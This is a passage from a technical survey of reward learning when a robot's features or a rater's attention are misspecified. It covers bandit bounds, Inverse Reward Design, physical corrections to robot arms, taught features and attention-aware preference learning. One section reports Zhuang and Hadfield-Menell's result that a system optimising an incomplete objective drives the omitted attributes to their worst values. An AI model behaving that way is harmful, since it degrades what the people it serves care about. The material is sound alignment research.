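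Getting much closer can be infeasible. For 1,000 features, their lower bound implies that some feature maps would require a learner to try more than 10¹³ actions to get within 2ε of the best. In high dimensions, very many feature vectors can be nearly perpendicular to each other, so a single excellent action can go undetected among them even though the linear formula is never wrong by more than ε.

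With noisy rewards, their bound on the regret over N rounds is of order

√(dN·log(Nk)) + εN√d·log N.

The second term grows in proportion to N. Ignoring logarithms, it overtakes the first after about 1/ε² rounds, which is 10,000 rounds for ε = 0.01. After that, the wrong features do more harm than the lack of data.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) points out that earlier guarantees for misspecified problems all had such a linear term. It avoids the term by assuming the formula is badly wrong only for actions much worse than the best one. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) develops the same idea. But the assumption requires the formula to be exact at the best action, which a designer who has forgotten noise has no particular reason to expect.

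The factor √d doesn't appear when the aim is only to predict. Lattimore and colleagues note that if future episodes resemble past ones, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε². A learner can therefore predict the rater's choices well and still pick a poor episode, because choosing the highest predicted score favours episodes whose scores are overestimated.

### Optimising an incomplete score

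Even perfect weights on the listed features wouldn't remove the danger of leaving others out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them. The person always wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its objective.

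This need not harm the person. If two attributes trade one for one and the person values them equally, moving resources between them leaves the person no worse off. The main theorem gives a condition under which the person's loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. When this holds, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee, and it can arise from diminishing returns, rising costs or both.

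In a weighted sum, each extra unit of speed adds the same amount to the score, so going faster can help at first and hurt later only if the harm from an omitted feature grows faster than speed does. Suppose the true score is speed minus noise, where noise is a quarter of the speed squared and is not among the learner's features. The true score rises to 1 at a speed of 2, falls back to 0 at 4 and reaches −15 at 10. A learner that sees only runs at speeds up to 2 gives speed a positive weight, which is correct for those runs. A planner that maximises the learned score then drives as fast as the motor allows.

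Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can't sum to more than 100. The system optimises only revenue and engagement. If the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach 0. The final state is worse than the starting point, but the loss is limited. The example doesn't meet all of the theorem's assumptions, because reducing an attribute further below zero increases its square and so uses up more of the 100.

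One remedy is for the robot to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. To do this, it must avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective as the world changes. At each stage, the objective should contain the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the robot must not waste resources or move too fast for the person to react. Without such limits, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

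Revising the weights can help even if the feature map stays the same. In the speed example, new comparisons between runs at speeds of 3 and 5 would make the weight negative and slow the robot down. Comparisons collected once, before the planner starts, can't make this correction.

### Staying uncertain about untested features

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer, Alice, who writes the weights by hand. She wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she tests her weights on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought about, and it may drive straight through the lava if it takes her weights literally.

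They propose treating the written weights as evidence about the true ones. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that Alice's weights w̃ produce on the training maps. The probability that she would write w̃ if her true weights were w is taken to be

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃),

where β measures how good she is at writing weights. No training run touches lava, so every possible lava weight explains her choice equally well, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It then draws a sample of plausible weight vectors and picks the route whose worst score across the sample is highest.

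Suppose a shortcut across one lava cell saves four steps worth 1 point each, and the sampled lava weights are −10, 0 and 10. The shortcut gains 4 points on average, so a robot that planned with average weights would take it. The cautious robot goes around the lava because the shortcut loses 6 points in the worst case.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, as does the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues. If the software measures features relative to one route, that route always scores zero, and the robot takes it unless another route is better under every sampled weight vector. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring features relative to their average on the training maps.

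In their simulations, this method greatly reduced how often the robot entered lava, but in the easiest version the map already contained a lava feature, and only its weight was untested. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw sensor readings per cell and had no lava feature. It still avoided lava, because the readings there were unlike those on familiar ground. The method did worse when the features came from a classifier trained to recognise only grass, dirt and targets, which had to put lava into one of those categories.

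The remedy therefore depends on some feature responding to the new situation. A robot that measures only speed would have no reason for caution after someone fitted a silent motor, because its features would look the same as before. The method also can't work if no weights come close to the rater's true criteria. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values, which a weighted sum probably can't turn into a sensible score. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, so they suggest it use its uncertainty to ask the designer more questions.

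### Bad measurements and unseen options

Sometimes the feature map contains the right criterion but the robot measures it badly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that can't observe the true state, such as where the pedestrians are. The learner infers the state from noisy observations using an imperfect model of the world and computes the features from its guesses, so the features are wrong even though the right weights exist.

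Their bound on the error in the weights has a part that vanishes as the rater answers more comparisons and a part due to the imperfect model, which doesn't. Better sensors or a better model would reduce the second part, whereas neither would help with a criterion that the map omits. (A third part comes from the regularisation that keeps the fit stable.)

The bound requires errors in the robot's beliefs to fade over time. The condition for this is (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1, where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the possible next states from any two starting states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations in any two states. A robot that moves one cell at a time fails the condition because two distant cells have no next cell in common, so κ_P = 0 and the left side is at least 1. The theorem doesn't cover such a robot, but it may still learn well, since the condition is sufficient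 but not necessary.

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The mistake is in the robot's list of rejected alternatives, not in the features or the weights.

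In one simulation, a person demonstrates a route but considers only routes that end at the goal, all of which cross lava. The robot assumes the person also considered a route that avoids lava and never reaches the goal, so it infers badly wrong weights. In the worst cases, a person picks the best option they can see, which is the worst on the robot's list, and the robot learns roughly the opposite of what the person wants.

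Some of these mistakes do no harm. If the person would make the same choice from the assumed list as from the true one, and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped, the average loss compared with knowing the true list is exactly zero. In randomised tests, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake, though a few losses were large. Asking the person to compare two episodes largely avoids the problem, because the learner knows which two it showed.

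### What extra features cost

A missing criterion can be added as a feature, but more features require more comparisons. By the error bound of Zhu and colleagues, twice as many features need roughly twice as many comparisons for the same precision. Extra features also amplify whatever error remains. Going from 10 features to 40 doubles √d, so the ε√d guarantee of Lattimore and colleagues improves only if the added features cut ε by more than half.

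The simulations by Cologne and colleagues show when adding a single feature reduces error. The typical error in the weight on radiation, including both bias and random variation, was about 0.115 without the strong risk factor and 0.087 with it. For a weaker risk factor, the error was 0.087 without it and 0.091 with it, so leaving it out was slightly better. More data would reverse that, because random variation shrinks as data grows and bias doesn't. With ten times as many subjects, the error would be about 0.036 without the weaker factor and 0.029 with it.

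## A robot corrected about a distance it does not measure

A robot arm carries a cup past a person, who thinks it comes too close and pushes the arm away. The robot has a feature for its height above the table but none for its distance from people. The push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to study whether a robot can detect that none of its possible weights explain what a person is doing.

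Here too, the robot's features omit a criterion, but a push gives the robot more information than a choice between two episodes. A push has a direction and a strength, which can show that the person wanted something the features don't measure.

### How a push changes the weights

The robot follows the trajectory τ_R that scores highest under its current weights. When someone pushes the arm, the software spreads the displacement smoothly over the neighbouring part of the path, which gives a corrected trajectory τ_H. The ordinary method assumes that τ_H is closer to what the person wants and makes the update

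w ← w + α(φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)),

where α is the step size. The robot then replans the rest of the run. This resembles the update after a comparison that τ_H won, except that the step doesn't shrink when the weights already favour τ_H.

Suppose a person can push a simplified arm only sideways or down, and each newton of downward force lowers the height feature by one unit. She pushes with 10 newtons away from her body and 2 newtons down. With α = 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.2. The sideways force doesn't change any weight, because no feature measures sideways movement. Five such pushes lower the weight on height as much as one deliberate 10-newton push towards the table.

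### Looking for wasted effort

If she had only wanted the arm lower, 2 newtons straight down would have been enough. The score depends only on the features, so that gentler push would have received the same score under any weights. So no weights can explain why she pushed so hard sideways.

Bobu and colleagues turn this into a number. For each push u, the software finds u*, the weakest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and computes

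β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of independent directions in which a person can push (2 in the example). A high β̂ means that the push was an efficient way to change the known features.

| Push | Sideways and downward force (newtons) | Weakest equivalent push | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate push towards the table | 1, 10 | 10 down | 1 |
| Push away from the person | 10, 2 | 2 down | 0.01 |
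| Clumsy push towards the table | 10, 10 | 10 down | 0.01 |
| Gentle push away from the person | 1, 0.2 | 0.2 down | 1 |

The method works in the first two rows. The third shows that a clumsy push can look exactly like a push about a missing feature. The last row shows the opposite mistake. A gentle push away from the body looks as well explained as a deliberate push down, because β̂ depends only on the amount of wasted force in this example. The gentle push also changes the height very little, so one such mistake does little harm.

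The method then needs to convert β̂ into a probability. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, and fitted one distribution of β̂ to pushes about known features and another to the rest. With even prior odds, these distributions give a, the probability that a new push concerns a known feature. Writing ψ for φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R), the new weights w′ satisfy

w′ = w + α·p·ψ, with p = a·exp(w′·ψ) / (a·exp(w′·ψ) + (1 − a)·g(ψ)).

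g is a bell curve centred on no change, which describes the accidental effects of pushes meant to correct something else. When p is 1 this is the ordinary update, and when p is 0 the weights stay as they were. If p were 0.05 for the push away from the person, the weight on height would fall by 0.01 instead of 0.2.

If the curve g is extremely wide or extremely narrow, g(ψ) is close to 0, p is close to 1, and the robot goes back to learning from everything. The designer has to choose a width in between by checking the result on recorded pushes, a step the researchers could not automate.

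People often change several features by accident, so the software computes β̂ separately for each feature. This probably has a drawback, because a diagonal push meant to correct two known features at once would look inefficient as a correction to either one.

### The recorded pushes and the user study

Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people pushing a seven-jointed JACO arm while it carried a cup. They asked the participants to correct the arm's height above the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during the recordings. Afterwards, the researchers computed β̂ as if the robot had known only some of the features, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained depending on which features those were.

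β̂ was close to 0 for pushes about unknown features, while for pushes about known ones it was higher on average and varied widely. The difference was significant (F(1, 521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017), but this F value means that the type of push accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂, so a single push is rather weak evidence of whether the feature is known. In the recordings, pushes about unknown features also changed the known ones by amounts too large to ignore, which confirmed that the problem is real.

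Another 12 people then corrected the robot while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants first saw the faulty motion and the motion they should teach. They did every task with both the ordinary update and the cautious one, without knowing how either worked.

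The main measure was the gap between the feature totals of the robot's actual motion and those of the ideal motion. With the cautious update, this gap was smaller when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001) and not detectably different when it had the feature (p = 0.9991), so the caution didn't noticeably slow useful learning. The researchers also measured how far the weights travelled during learning, because a long path suggests they were swinging back and forth. The path was shorter with the cautious update when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), and not significantly different otherwise (p = 0.16).

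In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious update. The published p-value is 0.0046, although the degrees of freedom printed beside it would give about 0.02. Participants did not think that the robot completed the task better or understood them better. This is to be expected, because the cautious update only keeps the pushes from teaching the robot something unintended. A robot without a feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

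The participants also knew exactly what to correct. Someone at home with a vague sense that the arm is annoying might push less efficiently, and the robot would then ignore more pushes it could have learned from.

### From pushes to whole demonstrations

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea when a person guides the arm through a complete episode. It assumes that the probability of demonstrating τ is proportional to exp(β·w·φ(τ)), with w of length 1, and estimates w and β together. The probability depends only on the product βw, so β acts as the length of the weight vector. Leaving out a criterion tends to shrink the fitted weights, as the previous section explained, so the robot treats a small β as a warning that a criterion may be missing.

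Suppose there are three possible paths. The first stays near the table, the second avoids a laptop, and the third does neither but keeps away from the person. The two features are 1 for the path that has the property and 0 for the others. If she demonstrates the first path, the weights (1, 0) give it a probability of exp(β)/(exp(β) + 2), which approaches 1 as β grows. The robot therefore infers the right weights and a high β. If she demonstrates the third path, its probability is

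1 / (exp(βw₁) + exp(βw₂) + 1).

If neither weight is negative, this can't exceed ⅓, its value at β = 0, so the robot infers a low β whatever the weights are.

The example works only if weights cannot be negative. Otherwise, the robot could explain the demonstration with high confidence, because a person who wanted to be far from the table and close to the laptop would also choose the third path. Bobu and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more in their experiments. They compared 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and used 1,500 sampled trajectories to represent all the paths a person might have chosen.

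Twelve people gave one demonstration in each of four situations. The robot always had the same three features: efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop.

| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | the right weights with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | no | low β for all weights |
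| The same, from another starting position | no | "avoid the laptop" with high β, from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | no clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

The third case is the most worrying. From that starting position, some people who moved the cup away from their bodies also went around the laptop, so the robot could explain their motion well, but wrongly, as avoiding the laptop. Others took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, β was lower than in the first case, but the robot still slightly favored the laptop explanation. More varied demonstrations would help, but the robot cannot detect that it needs them.

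In the fourth case, the formula for the feature was at fault. The feature adds up the distance to the table over the whole run, so the best path drops to the table immediately and slides along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks more natural but scores worse. A low β can therefore mean a missing feature, a badly chosen formula, an awkward demonstration or a wrong assumption about how people choose, and the value of β doesn't show which. A high β also doesn't show that the demonstrations covered every feature well. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses that separate problem.

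The researchers suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, ignore the input, or plan mainly for the parts of the task it understands. But the robot can't tell from β what to ask for. They also expect detection to get harder as the feature map grows, because some set of weights will then fit almost any single demonstration.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the person teaches the robot the missing feature. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks her for feature traces, in which she moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to her body, for example, she starts with the robot's hand right in front of her and moves it away until she is comfortable.

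She doesn't have to give any numbers. The software assumes that the feature decreases along the trace, and trains a small neural network f to reproduce that order. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the network should make

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(f(s) − f(s′))

as close to 1 as possible. This is the logistic model for comparing episodes, applied to single states and a single feature. A trace of 31 states, about the average length in the experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs, and ten traces give 4,650. The pairs are far from independent, since neighbouring states are nearly the same, but they are still much cheaper to collect than separate judgements.

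If the network learned only from the order of states within each trace, every trace could have its own scale. The training therefore also pushes the network to give all starting states the same value and all end states the same value. If a trace has to start or stop partway, the person can mark that point with a percentage.

The robot adds the new feature to its map with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it could not explain. The implementation updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. If the push of 10 newtons sideways and 2 down reduces closeness to the person by 10 units, the weight on closeness falls by 1 and the weight on height stays the same. The new feature is a sum over states, so the score is still a weighted sum of additive features.

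Katz and colleagues also added a learned feature to a hand-made list, but their network had to learn the feature from the same comparisons that determined the weights. Traces let the robot learn the feature separately, but the person must know what the missing feature is and be able to demonstrate it with the arm. That is easy for distance to a laptop and much harder for something like comfort.

An expert taught the real arm six features. Four traces were enough for height above the table and for distance to a laptop. A more complicated feature, which discouraged passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and ten captured only its general shape. The network learned badly from positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. The designer no longer has to write the feature but still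 has to choose the network's inputs.

Because of the pandemic, the test with 12 non-experts took place online. They dragged a simulated arm with a cursor and gave ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than those an expert taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096). All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study did not test whether people can identify and teach a missing feature when they know only that the robot's behavior bothers them.

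### Taught features against raw states

The alternative is to skip features and train a network to compute the reward directly from the positions of the joints and objects. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method of this kind that learns from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third that mattered. The competing network also received the two known features, and its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces.

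They checked the learned rewards at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach. The rewards with a taught feature were more accurate for every amount of data they tried (F(1, 595) = 336, p < 0.0001), and they improved steadily with more traces. The raw-state network did not improve steadily with up to ten demonstrations. The taught features also led to better motions on 100 new pairs of start and goal positions.

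The advantage remained when non-experts taught the missing feature, even though the raw-state network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. It disappeared when the robot had to learn everything from scratch using only features that non-experts had taught. Several slightly wrong features, added together, gave a reward that was not reliably better than the raw-state network's. The researchers attribute this to the awkward simulator, an explanation that is plausible but untested.

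Their comparison also favours their method because the true reward was always a weighted sum of the features that people taught, so the method started with the right structure. In addition, a trace ranks its states by a single feature, whereas a demonstration only shows that a path is good as a whole. Some of the method's advantage may come from this extra teaching rather than from having features.

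### Learning without a feature map

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, argue for dropping predefined features. A factory worker who wants a robot to attach chair legs knows the task but not how to program the robot, and nobody can prepare features for every task such workers will think of. If the reward is a flexible function of the robot's state, corrections are not limited to a fixed list of features.

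Such a function normally needs a lot of data, so the software generates extra comparisons. It makes slightly deformed copies of each demonstration and trains a network to score the person's version higher. A correction should score higher than both deformed copies of itself and the stretch of motion it replaced. When a person ranks two trajectories, the network learns from that ranking directly. All three kinds of input use the logistic model, and the robot can choose further questions by information gain.

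But even if the person doesn't care how high the arm is, training on the deformed copies teaches the network that the height she happened to use was right. Varied demonstrations should weaken this effect, but a few similar ones may not.

The strongest evidence for the approach comes from 500 simulated people with random weights on three features. Each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. DemPref, a Bayesian method that estimates weights on known features, did best when it had all three. With only two, it got worse as more answers came in, because it fit every answer using only those two. The network received no features and eventually produced better motions than DemPref did with two.

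Mehta and Losey also ran a direct test against feature traces. Ten simulated people taught a real UR10 arm three tasks: staying close to the table, avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. Each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. Mehta and Losey measured how far the true score of the robot's final trajectory fell below the best possible score.

| What the robot knew | Network without a fixed reward formula, compared with taught features |
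|---|---|
| All relevant features | equal on the table task, worse on the other two |
| One feature missing | better on all three tasks |
| No features | better on all three tasks |

The network was also given any available features. The method with feature traces received ten traces for each missing feature in addition to the 20 inputs, so it did worse than the network despite receiving more data. A later passage in the paper instead describes this method as learning the missing feature from its first four interactions, so the exact set-up is somewhat unclear. A third method, which assumed its features were complete, also did worse than the network in every incomplete case except the table task with one feature missing, where the difference was not significant.

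The study with 15 real people is less relevant to this dispute. Participants taught the arm with six inputs per method, and the network produced lower average losses than three alternatives. But none of those used features, so the study supports combining several kinds of input but does not support abandoning the feature map.

The two groups tested different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether raw states or taught features work better. The raw-state learner in the 2022 study by Bobu and colleagues learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's also learned from corrections and the manufactured comparisons. Bobu and colleagues measured the reward across the arm's whole reach. Mehta and Losey measured the motion on the task the person had just taught, and a network can get that right while being badly wrong elsewhere. Their measure is more useful for a robot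 that repeats one job, but a household robot that has to apply what it learned in a new place has more to gain from a good feature.

Dropping the feature map still leaves some assumptions. The network scores a run by adding up a reward for each state, so it can't represent preferences that depend on the run as a whole. And if the state doesn't include the person's position, training can't teach the robot to keep away from her.

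### Making a correction less ambiguous

More recent work tries to get a clearer message from the person. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines pushes with language. In a manipulation task, learning from pushes alone left a normalised squared error of about 0.10 in the weights, because a push around an obstacle also changes the robot's progress towards its goal. Adding language reduced the error to about 0.04. The error was equally low when the update used language without the push, but the language model's prompt also described the push.

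Words can also reveal that a feature is missing. The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the existing features capture a spoken correction, and adds a new feature if they don't. Unlike β̂, this suggests what the robot lacks.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) builds directly on feature traces. Ngui, McBeth and Amato note that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. In their system, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves the objects in an extended-reality scene. The features of the motion stay constant, so they can't be the reason for the edit. By moving objects, the person can also express preferences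 about the objects themselves, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, which they can't express by moving the arm.

In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of the four models learned which object to avoid from traces that moved the arm. When the traces moved the laptop instead, a model with hand-built measurements of each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature. Two graph neural networks, which had to learn such relations themselves, avoided too wide an area, and the 2022 method did not connect the feature with the laptop.

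Moving a laptop also changes its distance from every other object on the table, so some ambiguity remains. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it's unclear whether people would naturally move the laptop or just push the robot.

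## Features that are listed but poorly taught

A robot can have all the right features and still learn the wrong weights if the person teaching it neglects some of those features. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright and avoid collisions, but the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot measures that distance, but it can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker and colleagues, who use this example in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call such a feature underspecified.

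They give each feature i its own attention level βᵢ, which is zero or more. The probability that the person demonstrates the trajectory τ is then proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ)).

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations, so the learner can't use them to distinguish a neglected feature (βᵢ = 0) from an unimportant one (wᵢ = 0). More data of the same kind can make the learner more certain of a wrong weight, as it can when a feature is missing from the map. Suppose the arm can pass the laptop on the near side or the far side, and the true weight on the far side is 2. An attentive person would choose the far side 88% of the time, but a distracted person would choose it only half the time. A learner that assumes full attention would infer a weight of about 0 from the distracted person's choices.

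### Inattention or indifference?

Health economists have the same problem when they ask people to choose between options with several attributes. In *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) studied 1,432 Australians who chose between health states described by five attributes, such as mobility and pain. Their model estimated that only 22% to 28% of people considered all five, depending on how the researchers had constructed the pairs. When two attributes were the same in both options, the estimates rose to between 28% and 54%. However, some people the model classed as inattentive may have cared little about an attribute.

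The estimated share of people who ignored an attribute can depend heavily on the model. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, fitted two models to the same answers. They estimated that all the community health workers had ignored salary when they assumed that everyone who considered an attribute valued it equally, but that none had when they let tastes vary.

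Comparisons of episodes are just as ambiguous. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log-odds of an answer as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in score that the rater would see after careful thought, β is the attention they give to the pair, and η covers habits such as favouring the first option. An even split between two options can mean that they are equally good or that the difference is hard to notice. Xing proves that any set of scores can explain the observed choice probabilities, given suitable values of β and η.

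Attention also determines how informative each answer is. When β is small, the information in an answer grows with β², so if attention is halved, the learner needs about four times as many answers. This is a good reason to help raters notice the relevant difference instead of just asking them more questions.

### Sorting the features

To resolve this ambiguity, Merker and colleagues use two outside sources of information. The first is GPT-5.2, a language model they use to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. This removes features such as the distance to an apple on the table.

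The second is a set of simulated demonstrations. A person who attends to a feature tends to keep it at a similar level every time, so the software computes how much each feature's total varies between demonstrations. A variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another, so the software needs reference values for each one. To get them, the researchers simulate a person attending to each possible subset of the features, and record each feature's variance when the simulated person attends to it and when they don't.

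If neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, and the observed variance in laptop distance is six times as likely under neglect, the probability of neglect is 6/7, or 86%. The software combines such evidence across features and selects the most probable set of neglected ones. After this step, it has classified each feature as well taught, underspecified or irrelevant.

The variance test can miss some underspecified features. The researchers point out that a feature can also be underspecified because the training situations never made it relevant. For example, if an obstacle always stood at the edge of the workspace, the distance to it might hardly vary, and the test could mistake that distance for a feature that the person had carefully controlled. The test also treats the features' variances as independent, although moving away from one object often means moving towards another.

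In this first paper, the robot names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations. The learner relies on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest. Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm. On a normalised scale, the true score of the learned behaviour rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot first showed its own attempt.

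Much of this advantage came from how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The request was also ambiguous. When asked to focus on the distance to the laptop, some people moved closer to show a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as they could.

### A new starting belief

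*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons, so the person only has to pick the better of two trajectories. Methods that combine demonstrations and comparisons usually form a belief about the weights from the demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). But if the person neglected a feature in the demonstrations, that belief is misleading from the start, and the first answers are used to correct it.

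Merker and colleagues therefore edit the belief before asking anything. They approximate it by a bell curve over the weights and treat the three groups of features differently:

- For well-taught features, they keep the estimates and the uncertainty from the demonstrations.
- For underspecified features, they discard both and make the belief flat, so that everything the robot learns about these weights comes from the comparisons.
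- For irrelevant features, they centre the belief on zero. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the median precision of the well-taught features times the share of ten language-model votes that called the feature irrelevant.

The table shows a made-up example in which nine of the ten votes were that the apple was irrelevant. The ranges extend one standard deviation on either side.

| Feature | Group | Belief from demonstrations | Edited belief |
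|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to the person | underspecified | 0.05 ± 0.1 | flat |
| Distance to the apple | irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The flat belief still has limits, because the whole weight vector can't be longer than 1.

Suppose the true weight on distance to the person is 0.6, and the belief from the demonstrations has a precision of 100 for this weight. If two trajectories differ by 4 units in this feature, one answer adds at most 4²/4 = 4 to the precision, so it would take at least 25 answers to match the influence of the misleading demonstrations. Even then, the estimate would have moved only about halfway to the true value. With a flat belief, the estimate would depend only on the answers, starting with the first ones.

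### Choosing a comparison and directing attention

The robot chooses comparisons by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues do. Most of its uncertainty is now about the weights of the underspecified features, so the most informative pairs are usually those that differ in these features, and the robot needs no special rule to select them.

The robot can also tell the rater which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. Without such an explanation, a well-chosen question may seem pointless. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) notes that people can find informative questions arbitrary and even misleading.

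Earlier methods also tried to link an answer to one feature. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) assumes that a person intends each push on a robot arm to change only one feature, and the robot guesses which one. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) have the robot ask, after a person makes a choice, which feature was most responsible for it. Merker and colleagues name the feature beforehand, which can change what the rater looks at.

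After explaining a feature, the learner assumes that the rater ignores all the others. Suppose distance from the laptop and distance from the person both have a true weight of 0.6, and trajectory A is 3 units farther from the person than trajectory B but 4 units closer to the laptop. A rater who considers only the person picks A with probability σ(1.8) = 0.86, while one who considers both features picks A with probability σ(1.8 − 2.4) = 0.35. If the learner has explained the person feature but the rater still considers both, the learner will wrongly treat a choice of B as evidence that the rater wants the cup closer to the person.

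### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a utensil near a stove and another carrying coffee. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations while completely ignoring one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 cases. After each comparison, the researchers averaged the true scores of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest.

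Averaged over all cases, the edited belief did 13.0% better than standard active learning after 5 comparisons and 11.3% better after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 comparisons in the stove scene, when the simulated person neglected both the distance to the human and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better guide to what a user could expect, because the 30.8% is the best result across many cases and stages, each with only five random repetitions.

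The improvement seems to come mainly from removing the misleading belief. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less. Keeping the original belief but choosing questions about the underspecified features also did worse than the full method. Without editing, the bell-curve approximation did worse than the standard method, so the editing also had to make up for that loss.

Explanations made little difference when two features were neglected. When only one was neglected, performance with explanations peaked after a few comparisons and then declined, because the robot learned nothing from the answers about how to balance that feature against the others.

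The limit on the length of the weight vector explains the decline. Suppose again that the laptop and the person each have a true weight of 0.6. If focused answers raise the person's weight to 0.9, the laptop's weight can be at most √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. The robot then treats distance to the person as about twice as important as distance to the laptop, although the two matter equally. The researchers suggest widening the rater's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

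They also tried the method on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a cat. After ten comparisons, the edited belief led to paths that avoided both the cat and the stove, while the standard method carried the knife closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, the two methods behaved alike, probably because the available trajectories varied so much in direction that informative comparisons were easy to find.

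### The study with people

Twelve people then compared simulated coffee-carrying trajectories. Each tried all four combinations of edited or unedited belief, with or without explanations. For each combination, they made ten comparisons about a robot whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten about one whose demonstrations had neglected the human.

The edited belief and the explanations each improved the learned behaviour (p < 0.001 for both). Their separate effects were similar in size, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of the two (p = 0.002).

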